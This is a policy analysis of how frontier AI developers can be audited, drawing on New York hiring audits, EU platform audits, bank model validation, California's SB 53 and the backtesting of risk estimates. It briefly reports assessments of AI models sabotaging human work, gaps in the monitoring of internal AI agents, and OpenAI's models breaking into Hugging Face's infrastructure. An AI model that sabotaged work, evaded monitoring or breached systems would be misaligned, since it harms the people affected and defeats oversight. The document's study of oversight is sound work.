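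Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day would count as a separate violation. A developer that refused access for a year could owe $365 million, which is less than the EU's maximum penalty for a company with €20 billion in turnover.

Unlike the laws now in force, the bill contains a risk acceptance criterion. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Verifiers would at least know what to compare, but two competent ones could easily disagree. Suppose both expect a model to bring $50 billion in benefits a year and think the worst catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. If one puts the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If the other puts it at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion and the model fails. Nobody has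 good enough data to determine who is right. The department could order a further assessment to reproduce or validate a finding, but that would mostly reveal the disagreement.

The bill would also make a licensed verifier immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious injury that results from wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Perhaps few firms would take the work without some protection, since one lawsuit could bankrupt them. But the immunity removes one of the main reasons for a verifier to be careful.

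That leaves the threat of losing the licence. The department would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved turned out not to meet the acceptable level, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This is a strong incentive, but it also encourages verifiers to protect themselves by recommending far more fixes than they think necessary.

### Britain, South Korea and China

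The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, has a large technical staff but no legal power to demand access to a model, so it tests what developers agree to share. Its results show how much testers' skill matters. On Cybench, its testers got much higher scores from several models than the benchmark's original tests had. A regulator with full access but weaker testers could have recorded the lower scores and underestimated the risk. But voluntary access is least dependable when a regulator needs it most, because a company that expects a damaging result can delay, narrow the terms or decline.

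South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, lets the science ministry demand records from a company it suspects of a violation and inspect its premises. But the largest administrative fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any. The Act doesn't explicitly grant access to a model's weights.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services let regulators inspect companies that offer these services to the public. The companies must cooperate, explain where their training data came from, how workers labelled it and how their algorithms work, and give inspectors technical support. However, the rules focus heavily on controlling content. An inspector can use them to find out why a chatbot discusses a forbidden subject, but may learn little about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

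### How much confidence an audit deserves

A right of access doesn't determine how much an auditor can conclude. The table sets out the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues propose. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes the scale as running from limited to very high assurance, with engagements at the second level and above lasting at least several months.

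| Level | Time | Access | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Days or weeks in recent reviews | Some non-public information, much of it supplied by the company | Limited conclusions, mainly about a particular system | Yes; the best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | Months | Much more non-public information, including staff interviews and records of governance and security | Conclusions about the company as a whole, with less reliance on its word | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
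| AAL-3 | Months or longer | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Conclusions with few unchecked assumptions | Not yet |
| AAL-4 | Months or longer | Enough to detect deliberate concealment | The company has not deceived the auditor about anything material | Not yet |

Suppose the health-advice company claims it has never released a version that failed its tests. At AAL-1, an auditor might read the release log the company supplies and find no failures in it. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview the engineers and compare the log with other internal records. At AAL-3, it would look for releases missing from the log. It could rule out that managers had falsified the records and coached the staff only at AAL-4. The public might see the same sentence, "the auditor found no violations", in all four cases.

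Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for those closest to the state of the art. They want research and pilots to make the two highest levels feasible. Until that work succeeds, even an honest and competent audit will depend partly on the company's honesty.

In October 2025 METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models would sabotage human work in ways that could contribute to a catastrophe. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, though not with every part of the argument for it. Its reviewers assessed Anthropic's written case without free access to the company, so they had to take much of the underlying evidence as Anthropic presented it. Evaluators can also face limits when they work on site, as they did at OpenAI after the Hugging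 Face break-in.

Reviewers who attack a safeguard themselves tend to find more problems. METR found several unknown vulnerabilities in three weeks of testing at Anthropic, and in October 2026 it reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. These reviews examined something different from the 2025 review, so they are only loosely comparable to it. Still, trying to get past a monitoring system gives a reviewer much stronger evidence than reading that the system exists.

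Even a regulator with the same access as the company's own staff may learn only a limited amount, because the staff may not know how their systems work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues, who quote an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An auditor who interviewed that researcher about a safeguard might get a summary from someone who had never read its code.

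Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which resemble the oral defence of a thesis. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research or engineering and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. They would need to understand its design and behaviour deeply, but would not have to explain the model's inner workings beyond what the industry generally understands. If they failed, work on that piece and any release that depended on it would stop until they could show that they understood it.

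The proposed oral exam would catch a problem that access to files can't, but it is still only a proposal. People can also understand a system thoroughly and still misjudge its risks. Developers would object that stopping work is a severe penalty for failing an exam, especially if a competitor's country doesn't require one. The proposal does allow an appeal, and auditors would examine only a sample of the work.

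### Who should do the checking?

Some people want governments to do the checking, while others favor licensed private verifiers, auditors whom the companies choose and pay, or insurers. They disagree mostly about three problems: capture, in which the checker comes to serve the interests of the company it checks; a shortage of people who can do the work; and secrecy.

The risk of capture is most obvious when a company picks its own auditor. Suppose five firms offer audits, and each has an independent 20% chance of missing a particular serious fault. If the company can get a preliminary opinion from all five before it signs a contract, the chance that at least one will miss the fault is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, without anyone being corrupt. An auditor who wants next year's contract also has a reason to be lenient, even if this year's fee is fixed.

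Brundage and colleagues accept that this danger is real and propose standard contracts that prevent such shopping, disclosure of financial ties, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also want a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the accountants who audit US public companies, and urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they check. A regulator could go further by choosing each developer's auditor and paying it from a levy on the industry. The FRONTIER Act would license verifiers but let each developer choose which one to hire. It would also require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on whether the verifiers were independent in practice.

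Government evaluators don't need the developer's repeat business, but they face other pressures. A government that wants its own companies to win the AI race may not want its testers to slow them down, and officials may hope to work for those companies later. The US government keeps the terms of its framework for vetting models confidential, which makes the process hard to judge from outside.

Expertise is the strongest argument for bringing in private firms. Developers can pay far more than governments, and their methods change faster than civil service job descriptions do. This is much of the case Hadfield and Clark made for licensed verifiers in 2026, as Bodkin and colleagues report. Hadfield and Clark proposed that governments require verification and license private organisations to carry it out. Governments would need enough expertise to judge the verifiers, but less than they would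 need to test every model themselves.

Licensing doesn't create new experts. If a law made audits compulsory, developers, verifiers and regulators would compete for the same small group of people, and strict rules on conflicts of interest would make that group even smaller. A regulator might have to choose between someone who worked for a developer last year and someone who has never tested a frontier model. It may do better to accept the first person, disclose the connection and have somebody else repeat the most important tests. The UK institute's record suggests that a government can hire good testers if it makes the effort.

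Developers reasonably refuse to publish some of what an auditor needs to see, such as model weights or the exact questions in a test on biological weapons. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and firms they hire to attack their networks. An auditor could read the most sensitive material on site, give the full report to the board and in some cases to the regulator, and publish a shorter version.

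If the developer decides what to leave out of the public version of a report, it can remove embarrassing findings along with those that would be dangerous to publish. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would receive the verifier's report unredacted, and the department could review public redactions that looked too broad. But the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests, so the public would depend on officials to challenge a redaction.

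Insurers appeal to people who distrust both companies and governments, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require explicit cover from frontier developers that sell to the state. Insurance could work well for frequent, moderate harms. If claims against the health-advice assistant accumulated, its insurer would raise the premium or insist on a better filter.

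Insurers have little incentive to check the risk of catastrophes. An insurer that can pay out at most $10 billion before it goes bankrupt loses no more from a $1 trillion disaster than from a $10 billion one, so it has no financial reason to distinguish between them. It also has no past claims to help it estimate how likely either is. A government could require more cover or agree to pay the losses the insurer can't, but if it did the latter, taxpayers would bear the largest losses and someone would again have to check the risk on their behalf.

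Many of those who argue for outside checks would be paid to carry them out. Desai's firm is one example. Brundage and colleagues' paper has co-authors from METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models; UL Solutions, a testing and certification company; and the AI Underwriting Company. According to Desai, the AI Underwriting Company has a joint product with the accountants' association AICPA that combines a standard examination of a company's controls with certification and quarterly retesting of its AI agents. These groups' arguments are still worth considering, because people who do the work know where it goes wrong. But their claims about how often audits should happen, or who should qualify, warrant more scepticism than their descriptions of what an auditor needs to see.

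The developers' preference for voluntary terms deserves the same scepticism. A company that chooses its auditor, defines the scope and receives the report through its own board can keep an unwelcome finding private for a long time. A regulator could prevent this while leaving most of the testing to private experts, provided that it approves the experts, gets the full report when the company does and can order a second opinion.

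## Have compulsory audits found what they were meant to find?

Some laws already require outside checks of algorithms and risk assessments. New York City requires employers to have outside auditors check their hiring software, and the EU makes the largest online platforms pay auditors to check how they manage risk. US banks have long had their own teams challenge their models, under guidance from regulators. Since January 2026, California has been able to seek fines from AI developers that break their own safety frameworks, though it doesn't require developers to be audited.

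The two audit laws have produced a lot of reports, but researchers or officials who checked for themselves uncovered many of the problems that have become public.

### Hiring software in New York City

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. An employer that uses software to score or screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online and tell applicants about the tool. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and racial group, which is the group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool accepts 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and still comply.

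For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students at Cornell University checked 391 employers for audit reports and notices to applicants in autumn 2023. They searched as job applicants would, spending up to half an hour on each employer, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers that had openings in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. Two employers with identical software can therefore have different duties, and each decides for itself whether the law applies. When an employer has posted no audit, an outsider can't tell whether it uses no such tool, has decided that its tool doesn't count, or is breaking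 the law. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York, so the law changed some behaviour.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, if not most, violate that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Withholding an audit could save an employer money, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a far more expensive discrimination case.

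Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier result, because one audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and randomly distributed, an audit with 30 ratios would have an even chance of containing at least one low ratio.

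The more serious problem is that the ratios may be wrong. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose the tool in the example also assessed 50 people of unknown sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, and their ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.53. If it accepted them instead, women would become the most selected group, with a rate of 90 out of 150, and the men's ratio would be 0.83. On the worst assumption for each group, which Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge is unlikely to hold, 70% of the ratios they could check might be below 0.8. If the unknown applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, 28% would be below 0.8.

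Applicants can learn almost nothing about the tool from some audits. The law allows auditors to use invented test data when there isn't enough real data, and a few audits used scores from a random number generator. Random scores don't favour any group, so these audits will tend to produce ratios near 1 however biased the tool is. An employer can also post an audit based on other employers' data, with little or none of its own.

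### One problem or 17?

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then had his own staff examine the same companies, and they found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These potential violations involved issues such as audit quality and auditor independence. In a December 2025 report, the Comptroller called the city's enforcement ineffective.

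The count of 17 probably understates the problem, because all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. The review did not cover the much larger group of employers that had not published one.

In June 2025 the department's commissioner explained its difficulties to the city council, saying that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to fill the gap (Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). But when the department reviewed the 32 companies, it did not use its workbook for investigations or consult the city's technology office, though both were available to it.

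The commissioner also said that the department had received few complaints. That is weak evidence of compliance, since applicants can't complain about a tool they don't know exists. Complaining was also difficult. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was advised to complain to the employer. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller found that the department had this power and rarely used it.

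The city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It promised to monitor whether employers renew their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement.

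Enforcement may now become stricter. The department has a bigger budget, a new data analysis division and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale predicts more aggressive investigations and advises companies to inventory their hiring tools. But this is a forecast, and the Comptroller's figures are still the best evidence of how the city enforces this law.

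### The largest platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act leaves companies much less room to exempt themselves. Its strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines that the European Commission designates as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando and Amazon challenged their designations, and the EU's General Court ruled against them in 2025.

Each designated platform must assess its systemic risks every year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to children, and take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against them. It must also pay an independent auditor to check its compliance, and give the auditor access to its data and premises. The auditor's conclusion on each duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.

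The overall opinion is therefore hard to interpret. A platform that left a field out of its advertising database could get the same negative opinion as one that had ignored a serious danger to children. The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, but their value depends on whether the duty has a benchmark. An auditor can check an advertising database against the Act's list of required contents, but has no such list for deciding whether a platform has done enough about eating disorders among teenagers.

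The Commission's audit rules require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks the platforms use to judge their own compliance. An auditor without a better benchmark may judge the platform by the platform's own. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to be able to define the criteria themselves, instead of validating an approach the company has chosen. This would help, but two auditors could then apply different criteria to similar platforms.

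The Act also allows auditors to give no opinion on a duty if they explain why. In the first round of reports, published in late 2024, some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, because the Commission might contradict them a few months later, but it made the audits least informative about the duties that officials already suspected had been violated.

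The Commission's own investigations have gone further. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act, over misleading "verified" badges, an inadequate advertising database and obstacles to researchers who wanted public data. It had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports came out, so the audits can't have prompted it. All three violations concerned fairly specific duties, and the Commission didn't have to show that X had misjudged a risk to establish any of them.

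The case against Temu, an online marketplace, did concern a risk assessment. The Commission had test shoppers buy from the site, and concluded that customers were very likely to come across illegal products among its baby toys and small electronics. In July 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Temu had underestimated this risk, partly because its assessment relied on general information about the industry instead of data on its own marketplace. A preliminary view is an accusation that the company can contest. Still, the method is promising, because the test purchases let officials check Temu's assessment against evidence that Temu had not produced.

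### Models in US banks

Banks use models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate how much they could lose in a crisis. The people who check these models usually work for the bank, but not for the team that built them. In its 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve called for "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. It said this depends on the reviewers' incentives, competence and influence.

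Suppose a bank's model predicts that 2% of its small-business borrowers will default next year. The validators first examine the model's design and notice that the builders used data only from years when the economy was growing. They then fit a simpler model to data that includes a recession, and it predicts 3%. If the bank has lent $1 billion and loses half of each defaulted loan, the higher rate means $5 million more in losses that year. The validators can demand a correction, or limit the model's use until the builders have explained the gap. Later they compare the predictions with the defaults that occurred.

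Validators can do all of this and still fail if they lack influence. In January 2012 reviewers at JPMorgan Chase approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk of one unit's trades. A spreadsheet behind the model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The unit lost more than $6 billion that year. The model had brought the unit back within its risk limit, though it didn't cause the loss by itself. The bank's own inquiry found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried under pressure from the unit and may have been more willing to overlook flaws.

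It is hard to say how often validation succeeds. Government examiners can read a bank's validation files, but their findings are confidential, so outsiders mostly hear about the failures.

In April 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7. The new guidance keeps effective challenge but is more flexible. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, but they can still act against unsafe practices.

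The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own. Its only stated reason is that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". This is an odd reason to exempt them from scrutiny, since a bank probably knows least about how its newest models will fail. A better reason may be that the validation method doesn't suit them. The guidance defines a model as something that turns data into quantitative estimates, and a chatbot that answers customers' questions produces no estimate, such as a predicted default rate, that validators could compare with events.

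The guidance says that a bank's ordinary risk management should determine the controls for whatever it excludes, and it still covers other kinds of AI. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticizes the guidance for leaving bankers to work out the details themselves. Bodkin and colleagues regard banks' approach as the most mature discipline for managing model risk, so the exclusion is a bad sign for anyone hoping to borrow a ready-made method for frontier AI.

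### The first complaint under SB 53

The first prominent complaint under California's law came barely a month after it took effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as "High" in cybersecurity capability under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

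OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said proxy tests and its own experts' judgement had shown that this model lacked that ability. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, thought the wording was clear and that OpenAI had not followed it. The attorney general's office, which alone can enforce the law, said it was committed to enforcing it but would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

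The complaint shows that publication can be useful. The Midas Project had no special access, and found the apparent conflict by comparing OpenAI's framework with the safety report on the model. The students in New York could rarely make such a comparison, because most employers had posted nothing. An outsider can settle what the framework requires by reading it, but would have to test the model to find out whether it had long-range autonomy. That would first require a sufficiently precise definition of the term.

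A court might also hesitate to punish a company for breaking a promise with two plausible meanings. If so, SB 53 gives developers a reason to write vaguely, since a precise promise is easier to break.

### What makes an audit useful

Four conditions could explain most of these results. An audit needs a benchmark fixed in advance, a duty that companies can't avoid by classifying themselves as exempt, enough access to check their claims, and a regulator that re-checks a sample. None of the four regimes clearly meets all of these conditions.

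| | New York hiring law | EU platform audits | Bank model validation | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed benchmark | A formula but no pass mark | For some duties, but not for managing risk | The bank's own limits, though losses can expose errors | The developer's own framework |
| No escape by self-classification | No; employers decide whether they are covered | Yes; the Commission designates platforms | Partly; generative and agentic AI are outside the guidance | Partly; the law sets who is covered, but developers rate their own models |
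| Access | Often no access to the vendor's software or training data | Data and premises | Full, for models built in-house | Public documents, for outsiders |
| Re-checking | Weak, until the Comptroller stepped in | The Commission investigates selected platforms | Examiners can re-check, but findings are confidential | No routine re-checks |

New York's audit formula has no pass mark and has done little, and auditors haven't applied it consistently. Under the law's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits. By contrast, Illinois law has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions since January 2026, as well as requiring employers to give notice, according to Cunningham and Witt (2026).

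Adding a pass mark to Local Law 144 could backfire as long as employers decide whether the law applies to them. An employer with an impact ratio of 0.7 would have even more reason to conclude that its tool wasn't covered. Self-classification also undermines re-checking, because the city has no list of employers using these tools to sample from. The city could fix this by requiring every large employer to state each year whether it uses such a tool and, if it claims an exemption, why. Inspectors could then check some of the employers that said no. The EU AI Act has a similar weakness, since providers first judge for themselves whether their systems are high-risk.

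The bank and platform cases suggest that access is necessary but overrated. JPMorgan's reviewers could see the model and approved it anyway. Platform auditors can demand internal data, but they can't determine from data alone how much harm is too much. The bank case also suggests adding a condition to the list, the influence recommended in SR 11-7. A reviewer has to be able to delay a release or a trade when the people who want it are in a hurry.

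Re-checking audits is probably the cheapest improvement. Suppose a city receives 500 audits a year and a fifth of them are seriously defective. If inspectors redo 30 chosen at random, the chance that none of the 30 is defective is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. A small staff would therefore almost certainly learn that the system was failing.

A sample that size is a poor deterrent, though. Each defective audit has only a 6% chance of selection, so even the maximum yearly fine of $547,500 has an expected cost of about $33,000, which an employer might happily pay to avoid a discrimination suit. The city could strengthen the deterrent by inspecting more often, raising the fines, or targeting the employers it most suspects. Targeting costs the least, but it works only if inspectors also keep some random checks, since otherwise they will find problems only where they already expect them.

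## How can a risk assessment be tested against what happens after deployment?

To find out whether a risk assessment predicted the right amount of harm, someone has to compare its predictions with what happened after deployment. Banks call this check backtesting. Inspectors who redo an audit can discover that the first auditor was careless, but they are much less likely to discover that a careful assessment got the amount of harm wrong, because they work from the same evidence.

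AI developers have made few claims about risk that can be tested against what happens after deployment. None of the 12 companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored stated a probability of harm, and no outcome can clearly contradict a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

### From a judgement to a prediction

The invented health-advice company could test its limit of one serious harm per 10 million conversations in six steps.

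1. *Write a dated prediction.* For example: "From January to June 2027, version 4, with its present filter, will cause no more than one serious harm per 10 million conversations." If the company changes the version or the filter, it needs a new prediction.
2. *Fix what counts as harm.* The company might count any death or emergency hospital admission that two doctors, working separately, attribute at least partly to the assistant's advice. It also needs a cut-off date for slow harms, such as a cancer found months late.
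3. *Measure exposure*, which is the amount of use over which the company counts harms. If people hold 50 million conversations, the limit allows five harms.
4. *Count the harms*, looking equally hard in every month and region. In this example the company finds 12.
5. *Compare the count with the prediction*, allowing for luck.
6. *Apply a rule written before January* about how many harms would force a revision. Without one, a company that finds 12 can always decide that several of them were special cases.

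The fifth step takes a little mathematics, because even a product that exactly meets the limit will have bad periods. When harms are rare and independent, and the expected number is λ, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k harms:

P(k) = λᵏ e^(−λ) / k!

With λ = 5, the probability of 12 or more harms is about 0.5%, so either the company was very unlucky or its assessment was wrong. Its best new estimate is 2.4 harms per 10 million conversations, with a 95% range of roughly 1.2 to 4.2.

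A reasonable rule might be to investigate at ten harms, which a product at the limit would reach about 3% of the time, and to require a new assessment at 12. But this rule would miss many dangerous products. An assistant twice as harmful as the limit allows would cause ten harms on average and would reach 12 only about 30% of the time. Such products are much easier to detect over more conversations. Over 200 million conversations, the limit allows 20 harms, and a rule with the same risk of a false alarm would require a new assessment at 33. An assistant twice as harmful as the limit allows would reach 33 almost nine times in ten.

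The Poisson calculation also assumes that harms occur independently. A faulty update could injure six people in a week, for example. The 12 harms would then be weaker evidence about the usual rate than the 0.5% suggests, although the company would still have to explain the update.

### Harms that nobody reports

Suppose instead that the company receives five reports of serious harm, as many as the limit allows. If half of all harms go unreported, the true number is about ten, and a product at the limit would cause ten or more only about 3% of the time.

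That 3% is calculated as if the company had counted ten harms, but it counted five and doubled the number. A fairer test is based on how many reports to expect. At the limit of five harms, the company would receive 2.5 reports on average, and the chance of five or more would be about 11%. The company therefore can't conclude that it has exceeded its limit, but it has no good evidence that it has stayed within it either.

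A company needs to estimate how many harms it misses, and one way is to compare two sources. If it finds eight harms in hospital records and six in complaints, with four in both, it knows of ten harms, and the complaints include half of the hospital cases. If the complaints also include half of all other cases, there were 12 harms in total. This works only if the sources are independent. People who die at home without seeing a doctor may appear in neither, so the estimate will often be too low.

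The number of reports can also rise without any increase in harm, for instance after a newspaper covers one bad case. A company that compares two periods should check whether people's willingness to report changed between them.

### How banks do it

Banks have tested their risk estimates against actual results since the 1990s. Every day, a bank's model estimates a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Under the Basle Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996), regulators count the exceptions, meaning days with a larger loss than estimated, over the most recent 250 trading days. An accurate model should produce about 2.5 exceptions.

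The current rule, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, keeps the original three zones but renames the yellow zone amber. A bank that leaves the green zone is given a larger multiplier, which increases the capital it must hold against losses. The last two columns show how often chance alone would put a model in each zone.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier | Accurate model | Model exceeded twice as often as promised |
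|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 1.50 | 89% | 44% |
| 5–9 | Amber | 1.70–1.92 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.02% | 3% |

A quite inaccurate model can therefore easily stay in the green zone for a year. The Basle Committee knew this, and chose three zones because no single threshold would catch most bad models without also flagging many good ones. In the middle zone, the bank can present more evidence before the regulator acts. The Committee still preferred a clear, imperfect test to relying on judgement alone.

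The bank must document and explain every exception. If it can't calculate its result or its estimate for a day, that day counts as an exception, so it gains nothing by losing data. An AI regulator could adapt this rule by basing the limit on harms only on use whose outcomes can be traced. If the health-advice company could trace outcomes for only 20 million of its 50 million conversations, it would have to show no more than two harms among those 20 million, instead of five among all 50 million.

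Years of backtesting haven't made banks' risk models accurate. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (O'Brien and Szerszeń, 2017) found that large US banks' estimates were too cautious before and after the financial crisis. During the crisis, losses exceeded the estimates far too often, and did so in clusters. A model can thus pass backtests for years in calm markets and then fail in a crisis, when accuracy matters most. The health-advice company's risk assessment might fail in the same way if a new epidemic changed what people asked about.

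Too few exceptions can also be a warning. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports that about three dozen US banks had at most seven exceptions in total per quarter between spring 2020 and autumn 2021, then 10 to 30 per quarter until early 2023. Thirty-six accurate models would produce about 23 exceptions in a quarter of 63 trading days, so the earlier low counts look at least as odd as the later rise, which the article treats as a sign that some models were failing. The total may also hide a few banks with very bad models.

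### A quiet year

Banks can test their risk models against new results every trading day. Catastrophes from AI are expected to be so rare that a developer has no results to test against, and it may mistake their absence for success.

Suppose a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1%, a critic puts it at 10%, and a year passes without one. That outcome had a probability of 0.99 under the company's estimate and 0.90 under the critic's, so it favours the company's estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should now give the company's a 52% chance of being the better one.

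It would take 32 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the company's estimate over the critic's by 20 to 1, and nobody will be using the same model by then. A single catastrophe would favour the critic's estimate by 10 to 1, but waiting for one is not an acceptable way to test the assessment.

### Reactor estimates and the accident record

The nuclear industry has faced the same difficulty for 50 years. In a probabilistic risk assessment, its engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor's core, estimate how often each component fails, and combine the numbers to estimate the chance of a serious accident. For three recent designs, manufacturers estimated rates of between one accident in 10 million reactor-years and one in 1.4 million.

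Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, compared these figures with the historical record. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years and had eight core-damage accidents, or one per 1,900 reactor-years. Even the highest of the manufacturers' rates implied only about 0.01 accidents over that period. Counting the three damaged reactors at Fukushima as one accident reduces the total to six, which is still far more than expected. Raju also tested whether exponential improvement in safety over time or differences between regions could explain the discrepancy, and found that neither could.

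The backup generators at Fukushima show how such estimates can go wrong. The tsunami disabled 12 of the site's 13 generators at once. If each had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a given year, and the failures were independent, the chance of 12 failing in the same year would be about one in 100 billion.

Raju's comparison is less decisive than it looks, because the accidents happened in older reactors and the manufacturers' estimates were for new designs. Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) make a broader version of this objection in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a report from the US nuclear regulator. Using accident statistics means treating all reactors as interchangeable, although designs, sites and rules differ, and operators have made many changes since the early accidents. The regulator therefore relies on assessments of individual plants.

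Recent estimates for 61 US reactors had a median of about 5 accidents per 100,000 reactor-years, while the worldwide statistics that Siu and colleagues reviewed ranged from 10 to 200. Restricting the record to the United States makes the comparison fairer, but leaves only one accident, at Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. If the rate had been 5 per 100,000 throughout, the chance of at least one accident would have been about 17%, so the US record can't refute the estimates. It can't confirm them either, because Siu and colleagues calculate that it is compatible with any rate from 1 to 80 per 100,000.

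Anyone who backtests estimates of AI catastrophes will face a harder version of this choice. Pooling five years of data from ten developers would give 50 company-years of experience, far less than the nuclear record, and the developers would have used different models and safeguards throughout.

Differences between two assessments can also reflect how people did them. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 Japanese reactors with American ones of the same generation and broadly similar design. The average estimate was one core-damage accident in about 400,000 reactor-years for the Japanese reactors and one in about 42,000 for the American ones. Safety equipment added after Fukushima probably explains a factor of about two. The rest seems to come partly from the lower component failure rates assumed in the Japanese assessments and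 from other modelling choices, although the researchers couldn't measure each contribution. These estimates exclude earthquakes and tsunamis, which Japanese operators assess separately.

A regulator comparing risk estimates from two AI developers should expect similar problems. If one estimate is a tenth of the other, the developer with the lower estimate may be safer, or it may have made more optimistic assumptions about its safeguards.

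### Near misses and smaller predictions

Safety engineers can't wait for catastrophes to test their predictions, so they count near misses, events that could have led to an accident but didn't. The US nuclear regulator has a programme that estimates how close each incident came to damaging a reactor's core. If an incident left only one working safety system, and that system fails once in 1,000 uses, the incident counts as a thousandth of an accident. Two hundred such incidents would add up to 0.2 expected accidents, which a regulator could compare with a prediction even if no core was damaged.

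The method assumes that operators report near misses, that near misses have the same causes as accidents, and that somebody can estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would have failed. The last assumption is especially hard to meet in AI. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's infrastructure, nobody could say with much confidence whether the chance of it leading to a catastrophe had been one in a thousand or one in a million.

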